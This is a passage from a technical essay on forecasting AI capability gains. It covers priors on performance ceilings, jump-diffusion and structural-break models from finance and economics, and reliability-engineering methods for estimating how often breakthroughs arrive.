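Khatri and colleagues measured the ceiling of their best training recipe well. The fitted value varied by at most 0.015 across three repeated runs, so they adopted an error margin of 0.02. But a change in numerical precision had raised an earlier recipe's ceiling by more than four times that margin. Even for a single recipe, the estimate depends on which curve is fitted. For their longest run, which leveled off near 0.65, a logistic fitted to the first half gave a ceiling of 0.645. A power law gave 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out more of the early scores.

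The width therefore has to go on the ceiling of the next method. If L₁ is the old ceiling and L₂ the next one, the forecast for L₂ is

p(L₂ | old scores) = ∫ p(L₂ | L₁) p(L₁ | old scores) dL₁

The old scores affect only the second factor, and they put L₁ close to 40. The first factor, which describes how far a new technique lifts the ceiling, comes entirely from the forecaster or other data, so the contraction for the size of that lift is exactly 0, however many scores the old method produces.

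### Ceilings that moved

Other data can come from records of many models over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 5,000 language models and tested another 2,400 themselves. Most were downloadable models that people had fine-tuned in many ways. The researchers wanted to know how good a model can become after fine-tuning, given the computation used for its initial training.

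For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a logistic curve that 98 percent of models should fall below. The fitting method penalizes a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve toward the top of the scores. They preferred this to tracking the best model because the maximum tends to rise as people submit more models and can depend on one suspicious result. For example, one small model scored 48 percent on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8 percent. They let the curve level off anywhere up to 100 percent.

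Zhang and colleagues then split the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and checked each period's curve against the next period's models. On four benchmarks, which test knowledge and general reasoning, the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. An error of two points is large here, because only 2 percent of models should lie above the curve, and it could double that share. Too many newer models beat the old curve on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions. Later models, released up to March 2026, mostly stayed under the earlier curves, again with exceptions in mathematics.

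A second analysis used model size and release date instead of training computation. Its ceiling is the score that only the top 2 percent of models of a given size exceed. The table gives the fitted ceilings for models with 13 billion parameters at the earliest and latest dates in the data.

| Benchmark | Earliest | Latest | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics (MATH Level 5) | 3% | 94% | 6.2 |
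| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 15% | 52% | 1.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that some tasks quickly reach a stable ceiling set by model size, while the ceiling for mathematics keeps moving. On the knowledge test, small models are still far from the top and larger ones keep their lead. But in the table, even the knowledge ceiling rose by 1.8 in log odds over the whole data set, more than the technique in the invented example added. Fitted values at the ends of a data set are rough, but the knowledge ceiling seems to have been stable only in the later periods, so its stability does not seem to be a property of the task itself.

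The models also weren't a controlled sample, and some of the gain in mathematics may come from developers training them for the test. The researchers checked a different mathematics test for leaked questions and found no clear evidence of any, but they couldn't rule out a modest effect.

The study's most useful result for forecasters is that ceilings differ so much between tasks. A single prior for all benchmarks would be too wide for some and too narrow for mathematics. The study helps less with predicting a new method. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training recipe could shift the whole curve upward. They say their approach would detect the shift when too many models in the next period exceeded the old curve, but the forecast would already have failed by then.

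The chess experiments give another reason not to treat a ceiling as a property of model size. Across ten runs with models of the same size, Shen and colleagues estimated ceilings from 0.12 to 0.47, and the models with better initial training had higher ceilings.

### Choosing a prior for the next ceiling

A forecaster who is uncertain about the next ceiling still has to choose a prior distribution for it. The table compares three priors for a case where the old ceiling is 40 percent and a new technique has arrived that can only raise it. The first is uniform in percentages. The other two, a normal and a Cauchy distribution, apply to the gain in log odds, and both give a 50 percent chance that the gain exceeds 0.5. Very large gains are extremely rare under the normal distribution but fairly common under the Cauchy, which has heavier tails.

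| Prior for the next ceiling | Above 50% | Above 63% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 40% to 100% | 83% | 62% | 17% |
| Normal tail on the gain | 58% | 21% | under 0.1% |
| Cauchy tail on the gain | 57% | 31% | 12% |

The uniform prior builds in a strong assumption about a technique nobody has seen, though it may look neutral. It treats a gain of 1 point and a gain of 50 points as equally likely, and its median ceiling is 70 percent. The normal and Cauchy priors give nearly the same probability that the ceiling exceeds the developer's danger threshold of 50 percent, but their probabilities for a ceiling above 90 percent differ by a factor of more than 200. The old scores can't help us choose among the three priors, because they are equally probable under all of them.

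Time horizons have no upper limit, so a uniform prior would need an arbitrary cutoff. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a Pareto prior for such cases, in which the chance that the ceiling exceeds c times the current level is 1/c. The median ceiling is then twice the current level, and the chance of a ceiling more than 100 times the current level is 1 percent. They doubt this prior is a good guide, since growth along an S-curve is near the bottom or the top most of the time and passes quickly through the middle. They advise treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly.

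The heavy tail of this Pareto prior also makes its mean infinite, so a forecaster should report the median and other percentiles instead of an expected ceiling. The Pareto and Cauchy priors both have infinite variance, so the contraction formula doesn't work for either. To measure contraction, a forecaster could instead compare the width of the middle 50 percent of the prior with that of the posterior.

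A *drifting ceiling* changes in log odds each year by a random amount with a standard deviation of τ, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume a single next method. The uncertainty grows with the square root of time. If τ is 0.5, the chance that the ceiling is at least 1.0 higher in log odds is practically zero after one month, about 2 percent after one year and 16 percent after four. A drifting ceiling suits a field where many small improvements accumulate, as may have happened in mathematics, but it rules out a gain of 1.0 overnight. The forecaster has to estimate τ from a period in which the ceiling moved, because six scores from one method on a plateau would suggest a τ near zero.

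### Timing

Every probability in the table assumes that the new technique has already arrived. The chance that the model passes 50 percent by a given date is

P(above 50% by date T) = q(T) × P(L₂ > 50%)

where q(T) is the chance that someone finds a new technique and applies it to the model by then. This assumes that the user puts in enough effort to get close to the new ceiling. With the uniform prior, the result is about 4 percent if q is 5 percent, and about 42 percent if q is 50 percent. Making the prior on L₂ wider doesn't change q at all.

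A single logistic does little to avoid this difficulty. A higher ceiling does mean a later slowdown, but the link is weak and comes only from the shape of the curve. At the steepness in the invented example, multiplying the ceiling by ten delays the midpoint by only 2.5 doublings of effort. A forecaster who is unsure of the ceiling by a factor of ten could therefore still get a fairly narrow range for when growth will slow, despite knowing nothing about when researchers will invent something new.

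Sandberg and colleagues argue that the timing often matters more for decisions than the final level does. For example, a developer who tests a model today and will test it again in six months needs to know how likely a new technique is to arrive in between, and a prior on the ceiling does not include that probability.

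## Jump models from finance and economics

A prior on the ceiling leaves out q(T), the chance that someone finds a new technique by date T. A jump process provides both this chance and the size of the gain. The standard version comes from finance, where share prices usually move a little at a time but sometimes jump on important news.

### Drift, noise and jumps

Let z(t) be the log odds of a model's success rate after t years. A jump model with constant parameters is

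z(t) = z(0) + μt + σW(t) + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N(t)

The drift μ is the steady yearly gain, for example from tuning the existing method. W(t) is *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path whose value after t years has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t. σ sets the size of this noise. N(t) is the number of jumps in the first t years, and J₁, J₂ and so on are their sizes.

The jumps arrive as a *Poisson process*. In a very short time h, the chance of one jump is about λh and the chance of two is negligible, however long ago the last one came. λ is the arrival rate. The chance of exactly n jumps in t years is then e^(−λt)(λt)ⁿ/n!, so

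P(at least one jump) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Merton (1976), in *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, combined these parts to value share options. An earlier formula by Fischer Black and Myron Scholes assumed that prices move continuously, so they can change only slightly in a short time. Merton pointed out that real share prices have too many extreme changes for that, and split price movements into two kinds. Minor news and temporary imbalances of supply and demand cause the "normal" changes, while important news, usually about one company or its industry, causes the "abnormal" ones. In Merton's notation:

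dS/S = (α − λk) dt + σ dZ + dq

S is the share price, α its expected return, Z a Brownian motion and dq the jump part. k is the average proportional change in a jump, and subtracting λk keeps the total expected return at α. Taking logarithms turns this equation into the additive formula for z(t), with the log price in place of the log odds.

If m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the jump sizes, the change over t years has

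mean = (μ + λm)t

variance = (σ² + λ(m² + s²))t

The variance contains m² because even jumps of identical size add uncertainty when nobody knows how many will arrive.

### The chance of passing a threshold

Suppose the developer in the invented example knew the parameters. Jumps arrive at a rate of 0.3 a year, and their sizes in log odds are normally distributed with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5. The model starts at 39 percent, and the developer wants to know the chance that a jump takes it past 60 percent within six months.

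The chance of at least one jump is 1 − e^(−0.3 × 0.5), or 13.9 percent. Passing 60 percent takes a gain of 0.85 in log odds, and 62 percent of jumps are larger than that. Multiplying these two probabilities gives about a 9 percent chance that a jump takes the score past 60 percent.

This calculation ignores drift, noise and second jumps, but they make little difference. Including second and later jumps raises the chance from 8.6 to 8.9 percent. Adding a drift of 0.2 a year and noise with a yearly standard deviation of 0.1 raises it to just under 10 percent. The arrival rate matters much more. At 0.1 jumps a year the chance would be 3 percent, and at 0.6 it would be 16 percent. For the developer's danger threshold of 50 percent, the original parameters give a chance of 12 percent.

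A forecast interval can leave out the possibility of a jump. Without drift or noise, the 95 percent interval after six months runs from 39 to 75 percent. A 70 percent interval would contain only the starting score, because it cuts off the top 15 percent of outcomes and the chance of a jump is 13.9 percent. Developers therefore learn more from the probability of passing a threshold than from an interval.

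Extra continuous noise can't replace jumps because it understates the chance of a large gain over a short period. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the jump model gives a 5 percent chance of passing 60 percent in six months, while the jump model gives 8.9 percent. Over one month, the normal distribution gives about 1.4 in a million and the jump model gives 1.5 percent, roughly 10,000 times as much. The drifting ceiling has the same weakness.

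Merton describes a trader who makes this error by selling options and hedging them with the Black-Scholes method. The trader earns slightly more than expected most of the time, then takes a large loss when the price jumps. According to Merton, no finite variance in the formula would have protected the trader. Someone who forecasts capability without jumps could likewise have a good record for years before a jump causes a large error.

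### When a technique changes the slope

A technique may also speed up progress without raising the score at once. To model this, the forecaster lets the drift jump instead of the level. If the drift rises by K₁ at time s₁, the extra gain by time t is K₁(t − s₁), and later changes add to it in the same way. With jumps in the drift at rate λ, the extra gain has

mean = λ E(K) t²/2

variance = λ E(K²) t³/3

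With jumps in the level, the mean and variance grow in proportion to t. Slope changes therefore matter less at first and more later. The table compares the two for the example, using the same arrival rate. The slope changes are normal with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.5 in log odds per year, and only the first jump counts.

| Time allowed | Chance of passing 60%, jump in level | Chance of passing 60%, jump in slope |
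|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 year | 16% | 5% |
| 3 years | 37% | 42% |

A developer who tests every six months would have a good chance of noticing a change of slope before the model reached the threshold, but would get no such warning of a jump in the level.

### Learning about the next break from earlier ones

So far the developer has known the rate and sizes of the jumps. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) estimates both from a series that has already had several breaks. A later version appeared in *The Review of Economic Studies* in 2006.

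They divide the series into *regimes*, which are periods between breaks, and give each regime its own parameters. For an interest rate y in month t of regime j, the model is

y_t = c_j + φ_j y_(t−1) + σ_j ε_t

Here φ_j is the persistence (how strongly this month's rate depends on last month's), c_j is a constant, and ε_t is standard normal noise. A break can change all three parameters, so it is more general than a jump in the level.

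Pesaran and colleagues assume that every regime's c and φ come from one normal distribution with unknown mean b₀ and unknown spread B₀. (The noise parameters have a common distribution of their own.) This lets a forecaster use past regimes to estimate b₀ and B₀, and use those estimates to forecast the next regime. If the regimes were treated as unrelated, past ones would provide no information about the next. If past regimes were alike, the next one will probably resemble them, and the more they differed, the wider the range of plausible values for its c and φ.

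The timing works similarly. Each month, regime j continues with probability p_j and otherwise ends. This is the monthly counterpart of a Poisson process, with 1 − p_j as the rate. The prior for p_j is a *beta distribution*, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). After n months of the latest regime, the update is

p | data ~ Beta(a + n, b + 1), with mean (a + n)/(a + b + n + 1)

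So the longer a regime has lasted, the higher the estimated chance that it will last another month. For their main forecast, Pesaran and colleagues also estimate a and b from the lengths of earlier regimes, and get averages of 28.5 and 0.83. The latest regime had lasted 99 months, so these averages imply a chance of a break of about 1.4 percent a month, or roughly 50 percent over five years.

The 1 added to b counts one observed ending, which is right for a completed regime, but the latest regime hasn't ended. Without the 1, the chance of a break would be about 0.6 percent a month and 27 percent over five years. Counting that one extra ending therefore nearly doubles the five-year probability, even though the estimate also uses six earlier breaks.

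The forecast for month T + h, made in month T, then averages over what might happen in between:

p(y_(T+h) | data) = P(no break) × p(y_(T+h) | latest regime) + Σⱼ P(one break, at T + j) × p(y_(T+h) | new regime from T + j) + terms for two or more breaks

For each possible break, the computer draws new parameters from the common distribution. The forecast depends mainly on the latest regime at short horizons and on the common distribution at long ones. Because the number of breaks in the past data is uncertain, Pesaran and colleagues repeat the calculation for different numbers of breaks and combine the results by Bayesian model averaging.

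### The Treasury bill test

They tested the method on the monthly interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills, short-term loans to the government. They fitted the model to data from July 1947 to December 1997 and forecast the next 60 months. The past data best supported six breaks, in 1957, 1960, 1966, 1979, 1982 and 1989. The noise variance ranged from 0.016 in the early 1960s regime to 2.5 in the regime that began in October 1979.

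The table compares the combined forecast with one that uses only the latest regime and allows no new break. If a forecast's probabilities were correct, about 10 percent of the actual rates would fall outside its middle 90 percent range.

| | No new breaks | New breaks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error (root mean square), percentage points | 1.58 | 1.37 |
| Actual rates outside the middle 90 percent, 1998–2002 | 35% | 18% |
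| The same, 2001–2002 only | 67% | 0% |

Simpler methods did worse. A model fitted to the whole history without breaks had an error of 2.06 points, and one fitted to the latest five years had an error of 2.00 points. Averaging over the number of past breaks made almost no difference, because six breaks had a posterior probability of 82 percent and seven had 18 percent.

The combined forecast was clearly better, but Pesaran and colleagues made all 60 forecasts from a single date. Most of the advantage came from one event, a steep fall in interest rates after 2000, which they think was probably another break. A test with one break can't show whether the method gives breaks the right probability.

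Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2015), in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*, tested this method and several rivals on 60 US economic series and found that none was consistently best. For forecasts one quarter ahead, one of the models with breaks had the smallest typical error on 85 percent of the quarterly series, but the advantage was usually under 5 percent and not statistically significant on average.

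The ranking reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored models by the probability density their predictive distributions gave to the actual outcome. Models without breaks then came first for roughly 80 percent of the quarterly series and at least 95 percent of the monthly ones, though the average difference was again not significant. Many of the winners were simple models refitted to a moving window of recent data. A moving window adapts after a break has happened, which is enough for routine economic forecasting but would be too late for a developer who needs to know about a dangerous jump in advance.

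### With only one or two past breaks

Even with seven regimes in the Treasury bill series, the prior strongly influenced the estimated spread between regimes. The seven estimates of φ lie between 0.89 and 1.01, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, but the common distribution for φ has a standard deviation of about 0.44. Pesaran and colleagues estimate the spread by adding the squared differences between regimes to a fixed number from the prior, which they set at 1. The squared differences in φ add up to only about 0.01.

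Pesaran and colleagues also tested other values of the fixed number. Results were stable when it was 1 or more, but below 0.5 they judged that the common distribution allowed too little variation between regimes. The wide distribution gives roughly a 45 percent chance that the next regime has a φ above 1, which would make interest rates grow without limit. They therefore also ran a version that rules this out, and its forecast errors were nearly the same.

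A history with one or two breaks contains far less information. Suppose the developer has seen two earlier techniques, which raised the log odds by 0.5 and 1.5. The average gain is 1.0, as before, and the standard deviation is 0.71. If gains are normally distributed, with the usual uninformative prior on their mean and spread, the forecast for the third gain is a Cauchy distribution, the heavy-tailed curve also used as a prior for the next ceiling.

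The chance that the next gain exceeds 0.85, enough to pass 60 percent, falls from 62 to 55 percent. This change is small enough that even two past gains would give a usable answer for this threshold if the developer knew the arrival rate. The chance of an extreme gain changes much more. For a gain above 5.0, which would take the model from 39 to 99 percent, it rises from practically zero to 7 percent. With seven past gains of the same average and spread, it would be about 0.1 percent. With only one past gain, the developer can't estimate the spread at all, so the forecast needs a prior for it.

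Bauwens and colleagues make the same point about series with few breaks, where the estimated spread of the common distribution tends to be large. They also note that requiring a fixed number of breaks in the past data can concentrate the prior probability of a break near the end of the series, where the forecast begins.

Pesaran and colleagues center the next regime on the average of all past regimes, which suits interest rates because they can return to old levels. They also use an alternative that centers the next regime on the latest one. AI capability has risen over time, so an average of past levels would forecast it poorly. A forecaster could still treat jump sizes or growth rates as draws from a common distribution.

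### How economists set the rate of technological jumps

Economists have long used jump models for technology, and they take the arrival rate of jumps from very different sources. In *Optimizing Venture Capital Investments in a Jump Diffusion Model*, Bayraktar and Egami model the value of a start-up with drift, continuous noise and upward jumps, each representing a technological breakthrough. In their account, an early-stage company grows mostly by jumps, and the continuous part becomes more important once the company has some income. They suggest that investors estimate the rate and size of jumps from the track records of venture capital funds.

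A fund's record covers many companies, so it may contain enough jumps to estimate how often they happen. This is harder to do with AI developers because a new technique tends to spread between them, so ten models' scores may show the same jump ten times. A fund also chooses companies that look promising, so its record could overstate how common breakthroughs are.

Bayraktar and Egami give jump sizes an exponential distribution because it leads to explicit formulas, and they cite earlier models of research projects that used gamma and Weibull distributions. All three distributions allow only upward jumps, which seems right because a developer can ignore a technique that doesn't help. The normal distribution in the worked example makes about 2 percent of jumps negative. Replacing it with an exponential distribution with the same mean of 1.0 lowers the chance of passing 60 percent within six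 months from 9 to 6 percent, but raises the share of jumps larger than 3.0 in log odds from 0.003 to 5 percent.

*A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty* (Barnett, Brock and colleagues, 2023) includes a single jump in the productivity of green technology. The jump's yearly arrival rate is the world's stock of research knowledge divided by 448, so more spending on research makes an earlier jump more likely. At the starting stock of 11.2, the rate is 0.025 a year, which would mean an average wait of 40 years if the stock stayed constant. The jump multiplies productivity by 1, 1.5 or 2, a range based on forecasts of green technology costs.

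Barnett and colleagues chose the number 448 to match the timelines that various countries have proposed for green policies, rather than by counting past breakthroughs. They describe the expected wait as 30 to 80 years. If the rate stayed constant, the chance of a jump in the next ten years would be 12 percent for an expected wait of 80 years and 28 percent for 30 years. The model is useful for working out how much to invest if those timelines are right, but it doesn't provide evidence for them.

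Barnett and colleagues do allow for the possibility that their probabilities are wrong. They multiply the rate of each possible jump by

exp(−(v′ − v)/ξ)

where v and v′ are the value of the decision-maker's prospects before and after the jump. Harmful jumps therefore get extra weight and beneficial ones get less, and a smaller ξ means greater distrust of the original probabilities. An AI developer could weight dangerous techniques in the same way. It would make the safety decision more cautious, but the developer would have to choose ξ as well as the rate.

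A constant rate may also be wrong in principle. In *Investment Timing and Technological Breakthroughs*, Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2021) note that economic models commonly assume breakthroughs follow a Poisson process unrelated to market conditions. In their model, a breakthrough comes when conditions are good enough to cover the developer's cost, which the investing firm doesn't know, so there is no chance of a breakthrough while the market is below its previous peak. They consider the usual assumption relatively harmless for general-purpose technologies, but less so for those built for one industry, such as new aircraft. If AI techniques depend on research budgets, a forecaster could let λ rise and fall with spending, but would then have another parameter to estimate.

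Some of the best data on the shape of technological progress come from electronics. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records to track the leading products on 29 measures, such as memory speed. They counted a year as a substantial advance if the leading products improved by more than about 26 percent. They found that 78 percent of the runs of such years lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79 percent of the total gain on average.

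These results are compatible with a jump model but don't prove it. If every year had an independent 22 percent chance of an advance, 78 percent of runs would also last one year. The 79 percent partly results from the selection rule, since a period qualifies only if its first year has a large gain. Yearly data also can't distinguish a sudden jump from several months of fast growth.

M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in 204 measures. Adding data on the range of products, competition between manufacturers and other market features did not improve forecasts based on the history of the leading edge alone. Making the arrival rate depend on such indicators may therefore complicate a model without improving its forecasts of timing, at least in electronics.

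### Jump models of AI progress

Nobody appears to have published a jump model fitted to AI capability data. The nearest is Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a theoretical study of AI systems that do AI research. Each new idea multiplies capability A by a random factor greater than 1, and the next idea arrives at rate

λ(A) = κA^ε

If ε is zero, this is an ordinary Poisson process. If ε is positive, each idea makes the next one come sooner, and capability in the model becomes infinite in a finite but random time. The illustrations use an ε of 0.39, estimated in another study, and Li and colleagues state that the results are not forecasts of AI development.

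Their results do show how hard it would be to check such a model. They derive the number of ideas an observer must see to tell a rising arrival rate from a constant one. With an ε of 0.39 and ideas that each improve capability by 10 percent, their approximate formula gives about 29 ideas at a 5 percent error rate, even if the observer already knows the starting rate and how fast it might rise. They also warn that the modeler has to choose what counts as one idea. Combining several small ideas into a large one generally changes the distribution of waiting times, so the waiting times may no longer fit the model. A forecaster who counts new AI techniques faces the same choice, because reasoning models could be counted as one jump or as a series of smaller ones.

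Models that use real capability data leave out random jumps. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons has separate components for base models and for reasoning, so it includes one past change of method, but it assigns no probability to a future one. *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, a blog post by mattrunchey, proposes a model of financial bubbles for the same data, in which growth speeds up and oscillates as it approaches a critical date. The post doesn't fit this model to the data, because the series is too short to estimate its seven parameters.

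A basic jump model has five parameters: drift, noise, arrival rate, and the mean and spread of the jumps. Frequent scores let us estimate drift and noise fairly well. How well we can estimate the other three depends on how many jumps the record contains, and the arrival rate is the hardest to borrow from another field. Reliability engineers often estimate failure rates from very few failures and have methods for doing so, but economists who model rare disasters still argue over whether such estimates are meaningful.

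## Arrival rates from reliability engineering

Engineers who build reactors, aircraft and railway signals have to estimate how often dangerous failures will happen, usually after seeing few or none. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, covers how to make such estimates. Forecasters can use the same calculation to estimate a jump model's arrival rate from a count of past AI breakthroughs, and to measure how uncertain that rate is when the count is small.

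### From a count to a rate

If the arrival rate λ is known, the jump model's Poisson formula gives the probability of n jumps in T years. As a function of λ, that probability is proportional to λⁿ e^(−λT).

The usual prior for λ is a *gamma distribution*, a family for positive quantities. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and its mean is a/b. Multiplying it by the Poisson probability gives another gamma distribution:

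λ | data ~ Gamma(a + n, b + T), with mean (a + n)/(b + T)

The prior therefore works like an extra record of a events in b years. Averaging the chance of no event over this posterior gives the forecast:

P(at least one jump in the next t years) = 1 − ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + n)

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive the same formula for the time until a program next fails.

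A forecaster with no earlier record needs default values for a and b. The *Jeffreys prior* sets a to ½ and b to 0. Its advantage is that it gives the same answer whether the forecaster works with the rate or the average wait between events.

### Three breakthroughs in ten years

Suppose a forecaster counts three breakthroughs in the past ten years. With the Jeffreys prior, the posterior for the arrival rate is Gamma(3.5, 10), which has a mean of 0.35 a year and a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.80. The chance of at least one breakthrough next year is 28 percent on average, but 8 percent at the bottom of the interval and 55 percent at the top.

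The table shows how the answer changes with the count and the window.

| Record | Mean rate per year | 95 percent interval | Chance next year | Chance across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 10 years | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.64 | 21% | 4% to 47% |
| 3 in 10 years | 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.80 | 28% | 8% to 55% |
| 5 in 10 years | 0.55 | 0.19 to 1.10 | 41% | 17% to 67% |
| 3 in 15 years | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.53 | 20% | 5% to 41% |

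Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a decade contained two breakthroughs or five, and that difference alone doubles the forecast. In the last row, the window starts five years earlier, and the added years contain no breakthroughs, which lowers the forecast from 28 to 20 percent.

Starting the window at the first breakthrough is a more serious mistake. If the first of the three came four years into the decade, a forecaster who starts there has a six-year record. Counting all three gives a 42 percent chance of another breakthrough next year. But the first shouldn't count, because the forecaster chose the window to start with it. Leaving it out gives 32 percent.

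For a single year, the forecaster can use the 28 percent and mostly ignore the range around it, because a rate of exactly 0.35 would give nearly the same figure, 30 percent. The range matters more over longer periods, because every year shares the same unknown rate. The chance of a decade without a breakthrough is 3 percent if the rate is exactly 0.35, and 9 percent with the full posterior. The range also matters for the developer in the invented example, who wanted the chance that a jump would take the model past 60 percent within six months. With the same jump sizes as before, that chance is about 3 percent at the bottom of the interval and 22 percent at the top.

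Tian, Lewis-Beck and Niemi (2022), in *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications*, also warn that standard non-Bayesian intervals can differ substantially when the data contain little information. For three events in ten years, the simplest interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.04 to 0.64 events per year, which includes impossible negative rates. An exact non-Bayesian interval runs from 0.06 to 0.88. Bayesian methods avoid the choice between these intervals, but the forecaster has to supply a prior.

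### How many events it takes

The 95 percent interval runs roughly from the estimated rate divided by a factor to the rate multiplied by it, where

factor = e^(1.96/√n)

An arrival rate estimated from eight events is accurate to within a factor of 2, and one estimated from about 60 events is accurate to within roughly 25 percent. At 0.35 breakthroughs a year, eight would take 23 years and 60 would take more than 170.

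A forecaster could reach these numbers sooner by counting smaller improvements, but would then need to know what share of them are large. The difficulty would then be estimating the distribution of jump sizes rather than the arrival rate.

Counting each AI company's breakthroughs separately doesn't help much either, because even companies that didn't copy one another would be working on the same problems. Separately written programs have a similar problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as software engineers had once hoped. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one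 version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, ten companies may all find a technique in the year when it becomes feasible.

### When nothing has happened yet

A record with no events still puts a limit on the rate. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3. The 95 percent upper bound is therefore

λ < 3/T

Many AI benchmarks are only a year or two old. If a score has risen smoothly for two years, the underlying rate could still be as high as 1.5 jumps a year, which would mean a 53 percent chance of a jump in the next six months. A developer would need about 150 years without a jump to show with 95 percent confidence that this six-month chance is below 1 percent.

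The choice of prior matters most when no events have been observed. After ten years without a breakthrough, the chance of one next year is about 5 percent with the Jeffreys prior and 9 percent with a uniform prior on the rate. After three breakthroughs in ten years, the figures are 28 and 32 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini used the uniform prior for a program that has run for some time without failing. Under that prior, the chance that it will run at least as long again is one half, so someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. They also calculated what an engineer must believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the program has even odds of lasting another million. In one example the engineer must already have put those odds at 46 percent, and in another at almost 50, so the test contributes almost nothing. Likewise,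 a developer who concludes that jumps are very rare after a year without one must already have believed it.

### Software faults and undiscovered techniques

The calculations so far assume a constant arrival rate, but the rate of software failures changes as programmers find and fix faults. *Software reliability growth models* describe this change and predict the next failure. The Jelinski-Moranda model, from 1972, assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that every repair works. The failure rate before the i-th failure is then

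λᵢ = φ(N − i + 1)

It drops by φ with each repair and reaches zero after the last. The Goel-Okumoto model, from 1979, makes the number of faults random, with an expected total of A, and lets the rate decline smoothly:

λ(t) = A c e^(−ct)

The Littlewood-Verrall model, from 1973, treats the failure rate after each repair as a random draw from a gamma distribution. The distribution's mean usually falls as repairs accumulate, but a single repair can make the program less reliable. The model does not assume a finite number of faults.

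In AI, a finite stock would mean that researchers are running out of techniques to discover. Suppose the three breakthroughs came one, three and six years into the decade. The best-fitting Goel-Okumoto curve has an expected total of 3.4 breakthroughs, so on average 0.4 remain. The chance of a breakthrough next year is 7 percent, and the chance of ever seeing another is 33 percent. If the breakthroughs instead came after four, seven and nine years, the model has no best-fitting finite stock. A model with an exponentially growing rate then has a fitted growth of 24 percent a year and gives a 56 percent chance of a breakthrough next year.

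The constant-rate model gives 28 percent in both cases. The three dates contain little information about whether the rate is changing, because even at a constant rate their average would fall at least this far from the middle of the decade one time in three. A growth model fitted to them mostly treats chance variation as a trend.

Undiscovered techniques resemble software faults in some ways. Programmers tend to first find the faults that cause the most failures, so further testing brings diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini present, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Researchers may likewise find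 the easy, valuable techniques first and leave many obscure ones.

However, most of a program's faults are present from the start, while the stock of possible AI techniques grows. One advance can make another possible. For example, training a model to reason at length works much better if the model can already reason a little. The nearest equivalent in software is a repair that introduces a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini say that researchers had hardly studied this case, and that most growth models either assume repairs work or average out the setbacks. The fixed stock is therefore the assumption in finite-stock models that least suits AI, and it lowers the forecast. Littlewood-Verrall is a safer choice, but it too usually predicts a declining rate.

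Engineers don't trust any one reliability growth model in advance. Littlewood and Strigini recommend running several on the same program and using their past accuracy to decide which predictions to trust. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) does this with 51 months of data on how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's self-driving cars. It scores each model's forecasts and uses the model's past errors to correct its later forecasts. This method needs a long series of events, and with only three breakthroughs a forecaster could score each model at most two or three times. Even with plenty of data, the trend may not last. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that because reliability doesn't always improve, growth-model predictions can't support a reliability claim on their own,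 and that each new version of the software needs some road testing.

### A rate that rises with research effort

If more researchers find more techniques, the calendar is the wrong clock. Let r(t) be research effort, measured in money, people or computation, and let

λ(t) = κ r(t)^γ

Here γ sets how strongly the rate responds to effort, and κ is a constant to estimate. Effort has no effect if γ is 0, and doubling it doubles the rate if γ is 1. The gamma update still works for κ if we replace T with the sum of r(t)^γ over the past.

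Suppose effort has doubled every two years and will continue to do so. The next year then contains 43 percent as much effort as the whole previous decade. With three breakthroughs so far and the Jeffreys prior, the chance of another next year is:

- 28 percent if γ is 0;
- 52 percent if γ is 0.5;
- 71 percent if γ is 1.

We can't tell from three dates which of these is right. If techniques become harder to find as fast as effort grows, the rate stays constant however much companies spend. A forecaster who assumes a constant rate while spending is growing quickly is also choosing a value of γ, the one that gives the lowest of these three forecasts.

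Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about software. They assumed a constant failure rate for simplicity and noted that a changing rate would require even more testing, because the tester would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

### What testing cannot establish

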